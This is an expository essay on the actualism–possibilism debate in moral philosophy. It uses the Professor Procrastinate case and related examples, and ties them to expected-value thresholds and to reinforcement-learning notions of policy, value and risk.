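# When a planner may count on its own future good conduct

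## What it means to count on one's later conduct

Many acts are only the first step in a longer course of action. Someone who takes out a loan still has to repay it, and a surgeon who opens a patient still has to close the wound. Whether the first step was wise depends on what the same person does next, so anyone judging how good or risky it is must assume something about that person's later behaviour. Moral philosophers, decision theorists and economists disagree about which assumption is right. In ethics the disagreement goes back to the 1970s, and much of it has concerned a single example.

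In Jackson and Pargetter's version of the case, from *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986), Professor Procrastinate receives an invitation to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. It would be best for him to accept and then write the review. If he declines, the book goes to someone less suitable, which is second best. The worst outcome is that he accepts and writes nothing, because then the book has no review, or a very late one. If he accepted, he would keep putting the work off, even though nothing would prevent him from writing. Baker, in *Knowing Yourself*, calls the trouble "a vice, not a compulsion".

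According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), the original case comes from a 1978 essay by Holly Smith, published under the name Holly Goldman. In it, a graduate student wants the procrastinator's comments on a paper before giving it as a job talk. If the procrastinator agrees and provides good comments, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If the procrastinator refuses, the student will get mediocre comments from somebody else and a second-rate offer. If the procrastinator promises comments but never provides them, the student will get no offer. The ranking is the same as with the book review, but here it is clearer that the procrastinator's failure harms somebody else.

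### When accepting is worth the risk

Let a written review be worth 10, a refusal 6, and an acceptance with no review 0. Let p be the chance that Procrastinate writes the review if he accepts. Accepting is then worth

10 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 10p,

while declining is worth 6 whatever p may be. So accepting beats declining only if p is above 0.6. A professor who delivers four reviews in five should say yes (8 against 6), and one who delivers two in five should say no (4 against 6), even if the two are equally capable of writing reviews.

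Suppose the professor who delivers two in five reasons that he can set p to 1, because the review is entirely in his power and he means to write it. Accepting then comes out at 10, which is 6 points too high. The more serious problem is that the worst outcome now has a weight, 1 − p, of zero, so the estimate leaves out the whole risk, however large it is. If a missing review would lead to someone's death, and that outcome had a value of −1,000 instead of 0, the estimate would still be 10. A planner who kept p in the calculation would find that accepting is the better choice only if p is above 1,006/1,010, or about 0.996. In general, the threshold is (s − w)/(b − w), where b is the value of the best outcome, s the safe one and w the worst, and it rises towards 1 as w gets worse.

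Jackson and Pargetter treat it as settled that Procrastinate would not write the review. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), a philosophy blog post, considers the case in which he is overwhelmingly likely, but not certain, to fail. It concludes that he still ought to decline, although it would be good if he accepted and then, against the odds, wrote the review. The numbers support this conclusion, since accepting is worth 1 when p is 0.1. Accepting would be a bad bet even if he went on to deliver.

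### Predicting a choice that is one's own

Still, p is odd because, unlike the probability of rain or of a colleague meeting a deadline, it concerns a choice that Procrastinate himself will freely make. He might protest that he has no need to estimate that choice when he can simply make it. Baker puts the difficulty in terms of an agent's situation, which includes the objects around the agent, other people, and the agent's own skills. It is much less clear whether it also includes the agent's own will.

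Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, separates the question of whether one will do something from the question of whether to do it. A player can conclude that she will lose a match from evidence, such as how good her opponent is. She can also reach that conclusion by deciding to lose for a reason, such as saving her strength. Evidence that she will lose, however strong, does not amount to a decision to lose.

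Hieronymi thinks some philosophers go too far in concluding that a person making a decision must set aside predictions about herself. In one of her counterexamples, someone is sure that she will adopt a child because a friend who knows her well is sure of it, though she does not yet see the reasons as decisive herself. Her confidence does not stop her from making the decision. In another, someone becomes a whistle-blower partly because she is certain that her resolve will hold. If the whistle-blower may take evidence of her steadfastness into account, then Procrastinate may do the same with evidence of his weakness. His problem is that the evidence and his reasons point to incompatible futures.

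This gives "counting on oneself" a fairly exact sense. A parent who thinks it best to let a child cry can normally just plan to do so, treating the later decision as one she can settle now. A parent who knows that she will give in has to plan around her own decision, for instance by leaving her partner in charge and going out. Hieronymi regards this as an ordinary defect of agency that calls for a good strategy. Where no strategy is available, she recommends the next-best outcome, which for Procrastinate means declining.

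Planning around a decision is still different from treating it as out of one's hands. Hieronymi contrasts it with having a genetic condition that has a 30 per cent chance of turning into a terminal illness, whatever the patient decides. Procrastinate's p is also uncertain, but his decisions can change it.

In *Dated Rightness and Moral Imperfection*, her first paper on these questions, Smith (writing as Goldman, 1976) argued that nobody has direct control over their own future acts. A person can decide now that she will never read confidential letters about herself, and then change her mind when one is lying on the desk. Her decision may cause her later restraint, as her words may cause restraint in others, but the decision alone is not enough. Baker partly agrees. He grants that people control what they will do in the future, but adds that long experience shows this control to be imperfect.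 That seems right for forecasting, but it leaves open whether Procrastinate may treat his own laziness as an excuse, since he will have to answer for it in a way that he does not have to answer for a colleague's.

### Policies, values and risk

The book review requires only one forecast, whether Procrastinate will write it, but longer plans require many. In the mathematics of sequential decisions, a *policy* is a rule that specifies what an agent does, or with what probability, in each situation it may meet. Suppose Procrastinate's policy is to start the review with a probability of 1 in 20 on any free morning, and to finish once he starts. This policy and the number of free mornings before the deadline determine p. If he has fourteen, the chance that he starts on one of them is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.51, and he does better to decline. With the same policy and twenty free mornings, the chance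 is about 0.64, and he does better to accept.

A *value function* gives the total reward to expect from a situation or an act, assuming a particular policy is followed afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the mathematics of learning from rewards, defines the value of an act as the return expected from taking that act once and following a given policy from then on. With fourteen mornings, accepting is worth 10 if Procrastinate starts on the first morning and about 5.1 if he follows his habit, so accepting has no definite value until a policy is specified.

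The same holds for risk, which has the general form

risk of act *a* = P(harm | *a* now, policy π afterwards),

where P stands for probability and the upright bar means "given". *Recovery RL* (2020), an engineering paper, uses a formula of this kind for the chance that a system will at some point break a safety limit. It depends on the present state, the act and the system's current policy, and violations further in the future count for less. Anyone who calls an act safe without mentioning what comes after it has filled in π silently.

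One natural choice for π is the best policy available. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the optimal value of an act as the highest value that any policy can give it, a definition that uses no forecast of the agent's behaviour. With this choice, the risk that Procrastinate accepts and writes nothing is treated as zero. Possibilists in ethics hold that he ought to do whatever is part of the best course open to him, whether or not he would complete it.

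Actualists instead consider what the agent would actually do, so π is the policy he will follow, and the risk with fourteen mornings is 0.49. Estimating this risk accurately requires evidence about the agent, such as his record with past deadlines.

A more cautious planner may rely only on a policy that it can guarantee now. Control engineers do this with a backup policy. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) defines this as a policy that keeps a system inside a known safe region and can steer it back there from the surrounding states, within a fixed time and without crossing a safety limit on the way. Some control methods let a riskier routine run only while the backup would still work. The nearest position in ethics is securitism, which Timmerman and Cohen explain in *Actualism and possibilism* in terms of what an agent can ensure now.

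Goldman defined both what an agent can do and what it can now ensure. In the first, wide sense, an agent can buy a Coke from the machine five minutes from now if she can get up, can walk to the machine once she is up, can put in a quarter once she is there, and so on to the last step. In 1978 Goldman proposed a narrower test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents alongside the wide one. Under this test, an agent can now do something later only if she would do it then if she now wanted to. Procrastinate can write the review in the wide sense but may well fail the narrower test.

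What an agent will do can also differ from what it can now ensure. Procrastinate might be sure to finish the review if he firmly resolved to today, but if he is not going to form that resolution, the forecast is still bad. Or he might have twenty free mornings and no way to bind himself. The forecast would then favour accepting, by 6.4 to 6, even though nothing guarantees that he will write the review.

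### Why later conduct fails

Procrastinate is named for his weak will. Goldman's 1976 paper has a similar case, in which a lazy academic wonders whether to volunteer as his department's placement officer. If he volunteered and worked hard, he would find good positions for all the graduate students. But if he volunteered, he would in fact shirk, and most of them would find nothing. If he didn't, a competent colleague would do the job. He could fail at the job without changing his mind about what it requires.

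A change of preference is different because the later self doesn't see a failure. Goldman imagines a man choosing a birthday present for his sister, who would enjoy a record more than a book. If he buys the record, he will grow so fond of it that he keeps it, and he will have no money left for another present. If he buys the book, he will give it to her. Sometimes preferences change only because time passes. In Schwarz's *Rational procrastination*, Professor Procrastinate has an overdue phone call to make and prefers to play a computer game first and call in the afternoon. When the afternoon comes, he again prefers to play now and call later. Preferences are *time-inconsistent* when a person ranks two dated options one way in advance and the other way once the date arrives, with no new information in between. Economists attribute many such reversals to present bias, the extra weight people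 give to immediate burdens and rewards.

Later conduct can also go wrong through error or damage, without any fault of will or desire. In another of Goldman's examples, Jones, a faculty member, could go to the office and cast the deciding vote for a worthwhile language requirement. But a faulty notice has led her to think the meeting is routine, so if she went in, she would skip it and talk to a student. The student is in real distress, but Jones would think he was faking it to drop her course and would talk him out of seeking psychiatric help. He would later break down. If she stays at home, she will write her lecture notes and the student will find help without her. Hieronymi gives an example of damage, or at least tampering, in which neuroscientists have put a chip in someone's brain and will make her decide to do something she now despises.

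The threshold calculation treats all of these cases alike because it depends only on p, but they need different remedies. A side bet may help a weak-willed reviewer finish, but it would not help Jones, who needs a correct notice of the meeting. Neither information nor a reminder would help someone who will come to want the record for himself, so he should buy the book instead.

### All the facts, or the evidence

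The word "ought" also needs care in Jones's case, because she has no way of knowing that going to the office would end in disaster. Goldman separates an act's objective status, which depends on its actual circumstances and consequences, from its subjective status, which depends on what the agent believes about them. A doctor who treats pneumonia with penicillin when the patient has an undetected allergy to it does what is subjectively right but objectively wrong. Goldman thinks that Jones objectively ought to stay at home, although going to the office might be subjectively right for her. The lazy academic cannot defend his choice in this way, because he is in a position to know that he is lazy.

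Much of the ethical debate concerns the objective "ought", and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that its participants write as if there were a definite fact about what an agent would do in each situation. On that assumption p is always 0 or 1, so the threshold of 0.6 is unnecessary. Baker avoids the distinction between the facts and the agent's evidence by stipulating that his professor knows all the relevant facts, which real planners seldom do. Suppose a reviewer who has met nine deadlines out of ten accepts another book and this time neglects the review. She ought to have declined, judged by what happened, but she chose correctly on her evidence, which made accepting worth 9 and declining worth 6.

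## The view that the best course open to the agent is what counts

Suppose everyone, including Procrastinate, knows that he would accept the review and never write it. Possibilists hold that he ought to accept anyway, because accepting is part of the best course open to him, which is to accept the review and write it. They agree that he wouldn't write it, but deny that this affects his duty.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines possibilism as the view that, at a time t, an agent ought to do an act at a time t′ if and only if she can do it at t′ and it is part of the best set of acts she can perform from t′ until the last moment she can act.

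The definition refers to two times because a duty can lapse before the act is due. Goldman imagines a teacher who has promised his students a list of paper topics for Wednesday, puts off writing it, and arrives in class without one. If people can only have duties they can fulfil, he has no duty on Wednesday to hand over a list. Yet he has plainly done something wrong. Goldman's answer is that on Tuesday night, when the teacher could still have written the list, it was true that he ought to hand it over on Wednesday.

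The "best set of acts" is meant to cover the rest of the agent's life. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, illustrate this with Alice, whose ex-partner has invited her to his wedding. Going and staying sober would produce a net happiness of 20, declining and working on a paper would produce 15, and going and drinking would produce −20. She is able to stay sober but would in fact drink. For a possibilist, Alice's basic duty is to follow the whole course worth 20, and she has a duty to accept only because accepting is part of that course. Someone who weighted the outcomes by their probability would advise her to go only if her chance of staying sober were above 0.875.

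### From a puzzle about utilitarianism

Possibilism grew out of a logical puzzle that Hector-Neri Castañeda set in a two-page article, *A Problem for Utilitarianism* (1968). He took utilitarians to believe that a person ought to do an act if and only if it would bring about a greater balance of good over bad than any alternative. He added a principle about duties to do two things, which logicians write as

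O(A & B) → O(A) & O(B),

where O means "the agent ought to". In words, anyone who ought to do both A and B ought to do A and ought to do B.

Suppose a teacher, Tom, does the most good on a hot day by opening the window and shutting the door. By the principle, he ought to open the window, so opening it must be better than any alternative, including shutting the door. But he also ought to shut the door, so that must be better than opening the window. Castañeda concluded that utilitarianism is self-contradictory.

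Lars Bergström replied that two acts are alternatives only if they exclude each other. Tom can both open the window and shut the door, so there is no reason to rank one against the other. Dag Prawitz and Fred Westphal instead attached a time to each act and compared it only with other acts possible at that time. They also proposed that an act is permissible if and only if it belongs to a set of acts that would do the most good of any available. The Stanford Encyclopedia counts these as perhaps the earliest defences of possibilism, although neither philosopher used the name.

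Harold Zellner showed in 1972 that attaching times does not remove the contradiction. Cohen and Timmerman give an example with the structure he had in mind. Bill could agree to teach Ted's class next week and then teach it, which would be best. He could suggest George, who is a worse teacher. Or he could agree and not turn up, which is what he would do if he agreed. Agreeing is part of the best pair of acts, but it would do less good than suggesting George, because Bill would not turn up. Procrastinate is in the same situation, and we must choose whether to judge the first step by the best course it makes possible or by the course that would follow.

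Goldman, who favoured the second answer, set out the first with some sympathy in 1976, crediting it to Lennart Åqvist and Fred Feldman. She had noticed that comparing a future act only with its rivals at that moment gives Jones, the faculty member, two incompatible duties: to vote for the language requirement and, at the same hour, to encourage the student to see a psychiatrist. If every duty must come from a single best course, the conflict disappears. Patricia Greenspan defended possibilism against Goldman in 1978. In 1986 Feldman restated it in terms of possible worlds. In his version, a person ought to bring something about if it happens in some world she can still reach, and no reachable world without it is as good. Michael Zimmerman then adapted the theory so that "best" need not mean "happiest", which allows someone who cares about promises or rights to be a possibilist too.

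### Bad character as an excuse

If Procrastinate may decline, he escapes the work of reviewing because he is lazy. A diligent colleague who received the same invitation would have to accept. Possibilists think that a vice cannot exempt someone in this way, and they support this with a much nastier case.

A murderer can avoid killing anyone today or tomorrow. But if he kills one person today, he will kill nobody tomorrow, and if he kills nobody today, he will freely kill ten people tomorrow. Actualists judge each choice by what would follow, so they have to say that he ought to kill someone today, even though he could easily kill no one at all. A possibilist says that he ought to kill no one on either day, and so no one today. Goldman had foreseen this kind of objection. In 1976 she described a robber in a pawnshop who might avoid later wrongs by murdering the owner at once.

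Some of the horror here may have nothing to do with possibilism, since many people would also refuse to let someone kill one person to stop a stranger from killing ten. *How to Be an Actualist and Blame People* (Timmerman and Swenson 2019) gives a case without this complication. Gabi has $500. If she still has it tomorrow, she will be able to save three lives with it, but she would buy a tablet computer instead. Knowing this, she buys the tablet today to avoid doing wrong tomorrow. By the actualist's test, buying it tomorrow would be wrong, but buying it today is permissible. Timmerman and Swenson add the plausible principle that nobody is to blame for an act that is permissible on her evidence if she does it for the right reasons and for none of the wrong ones. It then follows that Gabi is blameless, which seems absurd.

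Actualists have a fairly good answer about blame. Suppose Daisy takes a drug to make herself forget that she promised to go to a relative's party, and then misses it. Many people would blame her because she caused her own ignorance. Timmerman and Swenson suggest treating Gabi the same way. If years of selfish choices made her someone who would buy the tablet, she is to blame for buying it, whichever day she does so. If she had no hand in forming her character, they accept that she is blameless, though they admit this is a little counterintuitive.

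Goldman also distinguishes what an agent ought to do from what he is obligated to do. A teacher has promised to return his students' papers on Wednesday. If he takes them home on Tuesday, their poor quality will discourage him and he will watch television, whereas if he takes his books home he will get some research done. Goldman thinks he ought to take the books because of this, but she grants that he is still obligated to return the papers. Similarly, a security guard who ought to be catching a burglar at the front still has a duty to check the back entrance.

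Both answers to the murderer's case are uncomfortable. An actualist can say that the murderer is a monster and that he owes his victim her life, but must still say that, all things considered, he ought to kill her. The actualist can reply that anyone who wants him to spare her today, knowing what he will do tomorrow, wants something that will leave ten people dead instead of one.

### How possibilism excuses bad character too

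Possibilists have a similar problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates with Apathetic Andy, a variant of a case from Timmerman and Swenson. Andy ought to give his spare income to charity tomorrow, but he will do it only if he spends this evening reading the philosopher Peter Singer, who argues that well-off people should give much more to the poor. Andy finds philosophy tedious, and if he plays video games instead, he will spend the money on more games. Yet playing tonight and giving tomorrow is something he *could* do, and it is one of the best courses open to him. So a possibilist must say that he may play, although this will make him more selfish and the charity will get nothing. An actualist says that he ought to read.

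In Timmerman and Swenson's version, the man is called Lazy Larry and his $500 would save three lives. His gaming also gives his opponents a tiny amount of extra pleasure. That makes playing tonight and donating tomorrow better than reading and donating, so possibilism implies that it is *wrong* for Larry to read the essays that would get him to donate.

The obvious reply is that Larry is not excused, because he will do wrong tomorrow when he keeps the money. Timmerman and Swenson answer with a version of the case in which Larry has misjudged himself and finds the willpower to donate tomorrow after all. He then does nothing wrong on either day by the possibilist's test. But he played games tonight while believing that three people's lives depended on his reading, and that does look blameworthy. They think the possibilist's least bad option is to say that an agent like Larry can be to blame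 whatever he does, even if he did nothing to get himself into that position.

Immerman's *Does Ought Imply Ought Ought?* examines a principle that may offer a way out. If Anita ought to walk the dog, it seems she also ought to ensure that she does, for example by setting an alarm if she is likely to forget. By the same reasoning, Larry ought to read Singer. But a possibilist who says this has to amend the theory, because reading Singer is not part of the best course open to Larry.

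The problem is more serious in the murderer's case. Suppose he could turn himself in tonight and spend tomorrow in a cell. The best course open to him is to stay free and kill nobody, so strict possibilism implies that he ought not to turn himself in. On this view, an agent with a dangerous flaw has no duty to guard against it if he is able not to give in to it. That seems at least as bad as excusing Procrastinate from a book review.

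### Duties to do two things

The principle that Castañeda used gives possibilists a more formal argument. It is hard to see how Procrastinate could have a duty to accept and write but no duty to accept, when he cannot do both without accepting. Possibilism satisfies the principle because, on this view, the agent ought to do every part of the best course.

A simple version of actualism violates the principle that an agent who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. Accepting and writing would be better than declining, so Procrastinate ought to accept and write. But declining would turn out better than accepting, so he also ought to decline. Jackson and Pargetter keep both duties and give up the principle. Goldman instead gives up one of the duties. She first considers the acts an agent can do immediately, picks the one that would be followed by the best results, and only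 then asks what the agent ought to do next. Declining passes this test, so Procrastinate now has no duty to do anything he could do only after accepting. He therefore has no duty to accept and write, and the principle does not apply.

Goldman can even keep a related principle, that if someone ought now to do a later act, she ought now to do whatever is causally necessary for it. Philosophers had worried that this principle absurdly implies that Smith ought to rob Brown, because if he robs Brown he ought to return the money, and he cannot return it without having robbed him. The principle does not imply this, because before the robbery Smith has no duty to return anything.

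She concedes that a long act made up of several shorter ones may turn out best even though its first part, taken alone, would not. Her preferred remedy is to apply the test only to acts of a certain "size", but she leaves the details for later. She also says that Castañeda's principle deserves "extreme scepticism". The argument is strong against anyone who thinks that Procrastinate ought to accept and write but ought not to accept. It does little by itself against Goldman, and the possibilist has to go back to asking why laziness should relieve Procrastinate of a duty he is able to fulfil.

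### Control over both steps

Zimmerman answers that duties depend on what a person can control. Procrastinate controls whether he accepts, and if he accepts he will control whether he writes. His future laziness, unlike a broken arm, would not take away that control.

Two cases in Timmerman and Swenson show the difference. John sees a child drowning and is too lazy to attempt a rescue. In the first case, unknown to him, sharks would have killed him before he reached the child. In the second there are no sharks, but halfway there he would have remembered an appointment and freely turned back. In both cases John is blameworthy for not trying, but he seems blameworthy for the child's death only in the second. A possibilist can explain this easily, since without the sharks John could have saved the child. An actualist who treats the turning back as a fixed fact has more trouble, because jumping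 in would not have saved the child in either case.

Timmerman and Swenson offer actualists a principle to cover this. Roughly, a person is to blame for a bad outcome if a series of acts would have prevented it and, given his evidence, he would have had a duty to do each act when he came to it. If John had jumped in, he would have had a duty to keep swimming, so he is to blame. They anticipate and reject the objection that this is possibilism in disguise, arguing that each side should accommodate what is right in the other.

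Goldman's defence is that the same act can count as settled for one question and open for another. If Green and White are driving towards each other and White is going to swerve right, Green should take the swerve as given when deciding what to do, but White should not, because the swerve is his to decide. Goldman applies the same reasoning to one person at two times. Possibilists will object that Green never gets to decide White's swerve, whereas Procrastinate will get to decide whether he writes. The two sides disagree about whether control that Procrastinate will have next month counts as control today. Securitists, who limit an agent's options to what it can ensure now, say it does not.

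### Prospective possibilism

So far, "best" has meant best given all the facts, including ones the agent cannot know. *Prospective possibilism* (Zimmerman 2009) builds on a different account of duty, on which people ought to choose the *prospectively* best option. The agent's present evidence determines how good an option is in this sense, as Kiesewetter (2018) explains in *What kind of perspectivism?* Zimmerman rejects the objective view. He also rejects the subjective view, on which duty depends on the agent's beliefs, because those beliefs can be unjustified. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Living with Uncertainty* gives the example of a reviewer whose unjustified bias convinces him that he ought to write an inaccurate and inflammatory review. On the subjective view, he would have a duty to write it.

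Using expected value here does not bring back the calculation with p, the chance that Procrastinate writes if he accepts. In a 2006 essay, Zimmerman applied expected value to all the acts that an agent can intentionally perform, and accepting and then writing is still one of them.

If the values are still 10, 6 and 0, and there is a chance q that illness will stop Procrastinate from writing however hard he tries, the plan to accept and write is worth 10(1 − q). This beats the 6 for declining if q is below 0.4. With a 10 per cent chance of illness the plan is worth 9, and he ought to accept. With a 50 per cent chance it is worth 5, and he ought to decline. The calculation leaves out the chance that he will be well but not bother to write, because a decision tree assigns probabilities to chance events such as illness and not to the agent's own choices. His missed deadlines can count against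 accepting only if they are evidence that he is *unable* to write.

Zimmerman later revised his general account of duty significantly in reply to a challenge from Holly Smith, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*. But in 2017 he still argued that what matters is what the agent can control.

*Probabilism* (2023) sets out a theory that does count the agent's own chance of failing. On this theory, a free choice is open until someone makes it, so there is no fact about what a person would freely do, only a probability. Suppose a doctor, Stella, can cure Bob with two injections (worth 10), harm him by giving only the first (−10), or leave him as he is (0). If probabilities of free choices count like any others, she should give the first injection only if the chance that she will give the second is above one half. Zimmerman holds that she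 should give the first whatever that chance is, as long as her evidence is that she can give both.

In another version of the case, Bob will die tomorrow unless he gets both injections, and the first alone would kill him today. Nearly everyone agrees that Stella should start, however unreliable she is. *Probabilism* uses this case to show that possibilist judgments are most attractive when the safe option is hardly better than the worst one. But the chance of her giving the second injection that is needed to justify starting is then close to zero, so an actualist who works with probabilities can agree that she should start. The case therefore gives little support to ignoring the chance of failure altogether.

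### Duty and forecast

Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism Has Control Issues*, describe actualists and possibilists as disagreeing about whether the mere truth of a statement about what an agent would freely do can affect her duties. Possibilists say it cannot, but they can still believe such statements and predict their own conduct as accurately as anyone else.

The possibilist can also use the forecast. Greenspan and Zimmerman distinguish unconditional duties from conditional ones. Procrastinate's unconditional duty is to accept and write, but if he is not going to write, he ought to decline. Even when he is not going to write, the possibilist denies that he has an unconditional duty to decline, because whether he writes is up to him.

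For other people, Procrastinate's laziness is a fact to plan around. Feldman says that a friend who wants to do the best she can should tell him to decline, even though the advice is strictly speaking false. Feldman compares this to advising a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to do so.

A possibilist Procrastinate with fourteen free mornings can tell the editor that he ought to accept, and that if he does, there is a 49 per cent chance that no review will arrive. Both statements can be true. If he puts the chance at zero because writing the review is his duty, he makes a mistake about the future that possibilism does not support.

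## The view that what the agent will in fact do is what counts

Actualists think that Procrastinate ought to decline the review. They agree with possibilists that accepting and writing it would be best, but they compare what would actually happen after each answer, and declining would lead to the better outcome.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple definition of actualism: at a time t, an agent ought to do an act at a time t′ if and only if she can do it at t′ and what would happen if she did it is better than what would happen if she did anything else at t′. What would happen includes her own later free choices. According to Goldman, possibilists value an act for the later acts it would *enable* the agent to do, while actualists value it for the later acts it would *lead* her to do.

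An actualist need not be a utilitarian. Goldman allows the later acts to get their value from the happiness they produce, or from being cases of keeping a promise or telling the truth. Actualism also doesn't excuse Procrastinate from everything he will fail to do. Once he has accepted, an actualist will say that he ought to write, because writing would have a better result than not writing. The prediction that he won't write matters to whether he should accept in the first place.

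### Worst outcomes and unused plane tickets

Perhaps the main objection to possibilism is that acting on a possibilist duty can bring about the worst outcome available. With a book review this is merely annoying, but Woodard describes a more harmful case in *What's wrong with possibilism*. Smith must say now whether he will help at a charity event next weekend. He could accept and help, but if he accepted he would stay away, the charity would collapse, and enormous harm would result. Possibilists say he ought to accept, however great the harm. Woodard finds it very hard to believe that Smith's future absence has no bearing on whether he should accept, since it seems to be one of the most important facts about his situation.

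The possibilist can reply that the absence matters in another way. If Smith accepts and stays away, he has done something wrong, and possibilism explains what, since it holds that he ought to have helped. Woodard calls this a good reply but thinks it looks much weaker in two parallel cases.

In one case, only Smith's own interests are at stake. It would be best for him to buy a plane ticket and board the plane. He could board, but he wouldn't, because (in the Stanford Encyclopedia's version) he is a little afraid of flying. It is hard to believe that he should buy the ticket anyway. Unless prudence and morality differ in how they treat facts about what an agent would do, his absence from the charity event should matter too.

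Goldman had already made this comparison, using the case of a woman whose doctor recommends a diaphragm instead of the Pill. She knows she will sometimes not bother to use the diaphragm, and it is important that she not become pregnant, so she chooses the Pill. Goldman thinks this is perfectly rational and sees no reason to judge it differently if the woman's motive is moral, such as not wanting to bear a child who would suffer from a severe genetic condition.

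Zimmerman answers that possibilism does treat the two kinds of case alike, because what matters in both is what the agent can control. Smith controls whether he boards, so he ought to buy the ticket and board, and therefore he ought to buy the ticket. This is consistent, but it means accepting the verdict that Woodard found incredible. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that philosophers of rational choice have mixed intuitions about such prudential cases. Still, the ticket seems a harder case for possibilists than the review. Much of the appeal of telling Procrastinate to accept comes from the thought that a lazy man should not escape a duty to others. Smith owes the airline nothing, and if he buys the ticket he only loses the fare.

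Woodard's other parallel replaces Smith's later choice with somebody else's. Rule consequentialists, who think people should follow whichever rules would have the best results, often tell an agent to do her part even when others won't do theirs. But the leading versions of the view make an exception when doing her part would cause a disaster. Possibilism makes no exception for disasters that result from the agent's own later choices.

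Woodard thinks the position is needlessly extreme. Someone could hold that Smith has a reason to accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him, and also a reason to decline, because of what accepting would lead to. When the stakes are high, the second reason could outweigh the first. Possibilists count only the first reason, and actualists count only the second. Woodard thinks actualism is easier to defend, because everyone already believes that an act's effects can count for or against it, while a reason to do one part of a plan that the agent won't finish is much stranger.

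### What a friend should say

A well-informed friend would tell Procrastinate to decline. Goldman describes a similar case, in which a political radical considers a job at a university whose social climate would turn him into a conservative elitist. A friend who foresaw this might well advise him against the job. Goldman argues that ignoring the same information about one's own susceptibility to social pressure would be irresponsible.

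Feldman replied that the best advice may be false, as it is with the contrary child. But the child, unlike Procrastinate, reacts perversely to the advice itself, so the adviser has to say the wrong thing to get the right result. If Procrastinate were told to accept, he would accept and then fail to write the review. He can also be his own adviser. If he knows everything his friend knows, he gains nothing by telling himself something false, and he still has to decide how to answer the editor.

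Here the possibilist needs the conditional duty to decline if he is not going to write. Michael McKinsey developed a more general version in 1979, which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes. McKinsey ranks all the courses open to an agent. Her first duty is to follow the best one. If she is not going to do that, she has a second duty to follow the next best, and so on down to the course just above the one she will actually follow. The encyclopedia's example is Ben, who has three buttons. Pressing none of them kills nobody, and pressing the first, second or third kills one, two or three people respectively. Ben violates three duties if he presses the third button and two if he presses the second.

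By this count, Procrastinate fails in one duty if he declines and in two if he accepts and writes nothing. This explains why declining is better, and it gives the friend something true to say. It also brings the two sides close in practice, since both can now advise a man who won't write to decline. They still disagree about whether he does anything wrong by declining. The possibilist thinks he does, because Procrastinate could have accepted and written, while Goldman thinks declining is what he ought to do.

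### Duties that do not fit together

The simple definition of actualism has a fault of its own, which Goldman illustrates with Jones, the faculty member who has not heard about the important vote. At the office, she can either attend the meeting and vote on the language requirement or see the student who needs psychiatric help. At home, she can research her lectures and then either write up her notes or make lunch, or she can wash the laundry and then either put it in the dryer or hang it on the line.

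Goldman uses no numbers, but adding some helps here. Let voting for the requirement be worth 10, talking the student out of getting help −10, writing up the notes 4, and hanging out the laundry 2. At the office, Jones would see the student and talk him out of getting help. If she did attend the meeting, she would vote for the requirement. At home, she would do the research and write up her notes.

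In an hour's time, Jones ought to attend the meeting, because that would lead to 10 and seeing the student would lead to −10. But she also ought to be at home doing research, because that would lead to 4 and doing laundry would lead to 2. She can't do both. Comparing each act with everything she could be doing in an hour doesn't help. On that comparison, she ought to attend the meeting, since nothing else would lead to as much as 10, but she also ought to stay at home now, because going to the office would lead to −10.

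Goldman's step-by-step test removes the conflict. Staying at home would lead to an outcome worth 4 and going to the office to one worth −10, so Jones ought to stay at home. The next comparison is only between things she could do once at home, where research is better than laundry. After that, writing up her notes is better than making lunch. Any course of action that starts with going to the office is wrong, including the one that ends with the vote for the requirement. Jones can fulfil all her duties because they belong to a single course of action.

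This method relies only partly on the forecast. Suppose that Jones would do the laundry if she stayed at home. Staying at home is still right, since 2 is better than −10. But research would lead to 4, so she ought to do it, even though she won't. Goldman can therefore say that people have duties they will neglect, provided that those duties come after a right first step.

Jordan Howard Sobel reached a similar view independently in *Utilitarianism and past and future mistakes* (1976). The Stanford Encyclopedia explains it in terms of *lives*, which are complete sequences of acts from now on. A life is *securable* if the agent can do its first act immediately and, having done that act, would go on to live the rest of it. The first act must be one that the agent cannot stop once it has begun, and so fully specific that it can be done in only one way. An act ought to take place if it belongs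 to the best life that is securable when the act begins and no act incompatible with it passes the same test.

Procrastinate can accept and write, but whatever he does now, he would not go on to write. A life in which he does both is therefore not securable, so he ought to decline. For the same reason, Jones has no securable life in which she votes for the language requirement. Goldman and Sobel both avoid the conflict by denying that an agent's best possible course gives her duties when nothing she can do now would lead to it. Possibilists reply that this lets an agent's bad character cancel her duty.

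### Jackson and Pargetter's two answers

Jackson and Pargetter hold both that Procrastinate ought to decline and that he ought to accept and write. A blog post, *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), quotes the distinction they rely on, between how to evaluate options and which options to compare. Actualists evaluate an option by what the agent would do if she adopted it, but which options to compare depends on the question. Procrastinate ought to decline if the question is whether to accept or decline. If the question is which whole course to follow, he ought to accept and write, because the result would be better than anything else he could bring about.

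He can't both decline and accept. Yet Jackson and Pargetter believe that an ethical theory should never make it impossible to do everything one ought. Their solution, which *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* quotes, is that he ought to decline only because he would not write if he accepted. If he does accept and write, that reason is false, so he has no duty to decline and breaks none by accepting.

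This ingenious theory answers the charge that he is bound to do wrong, but it is less useful to Procrastinate when he replies to the editor. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports the objection that the theory does not say which duty should guide him. He would fulfil one duty by declining, and the other only by overcoming a habit that he will not in fact overcome.

The way out also fails once the forecast is uncertain, as *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* points out. Suppose he is overwhelmingly likely, but not certain, not to write. Even if he does write, he was overwhelmingly likely not to when he accepted, so he still had a good reason to decline. He would then have a duty to decline and a duty to accept and write, and he could not fulfil both. The post drops the duty to accept and write, arguing that people have reasons for individual acts but not for whole sequences of acts.

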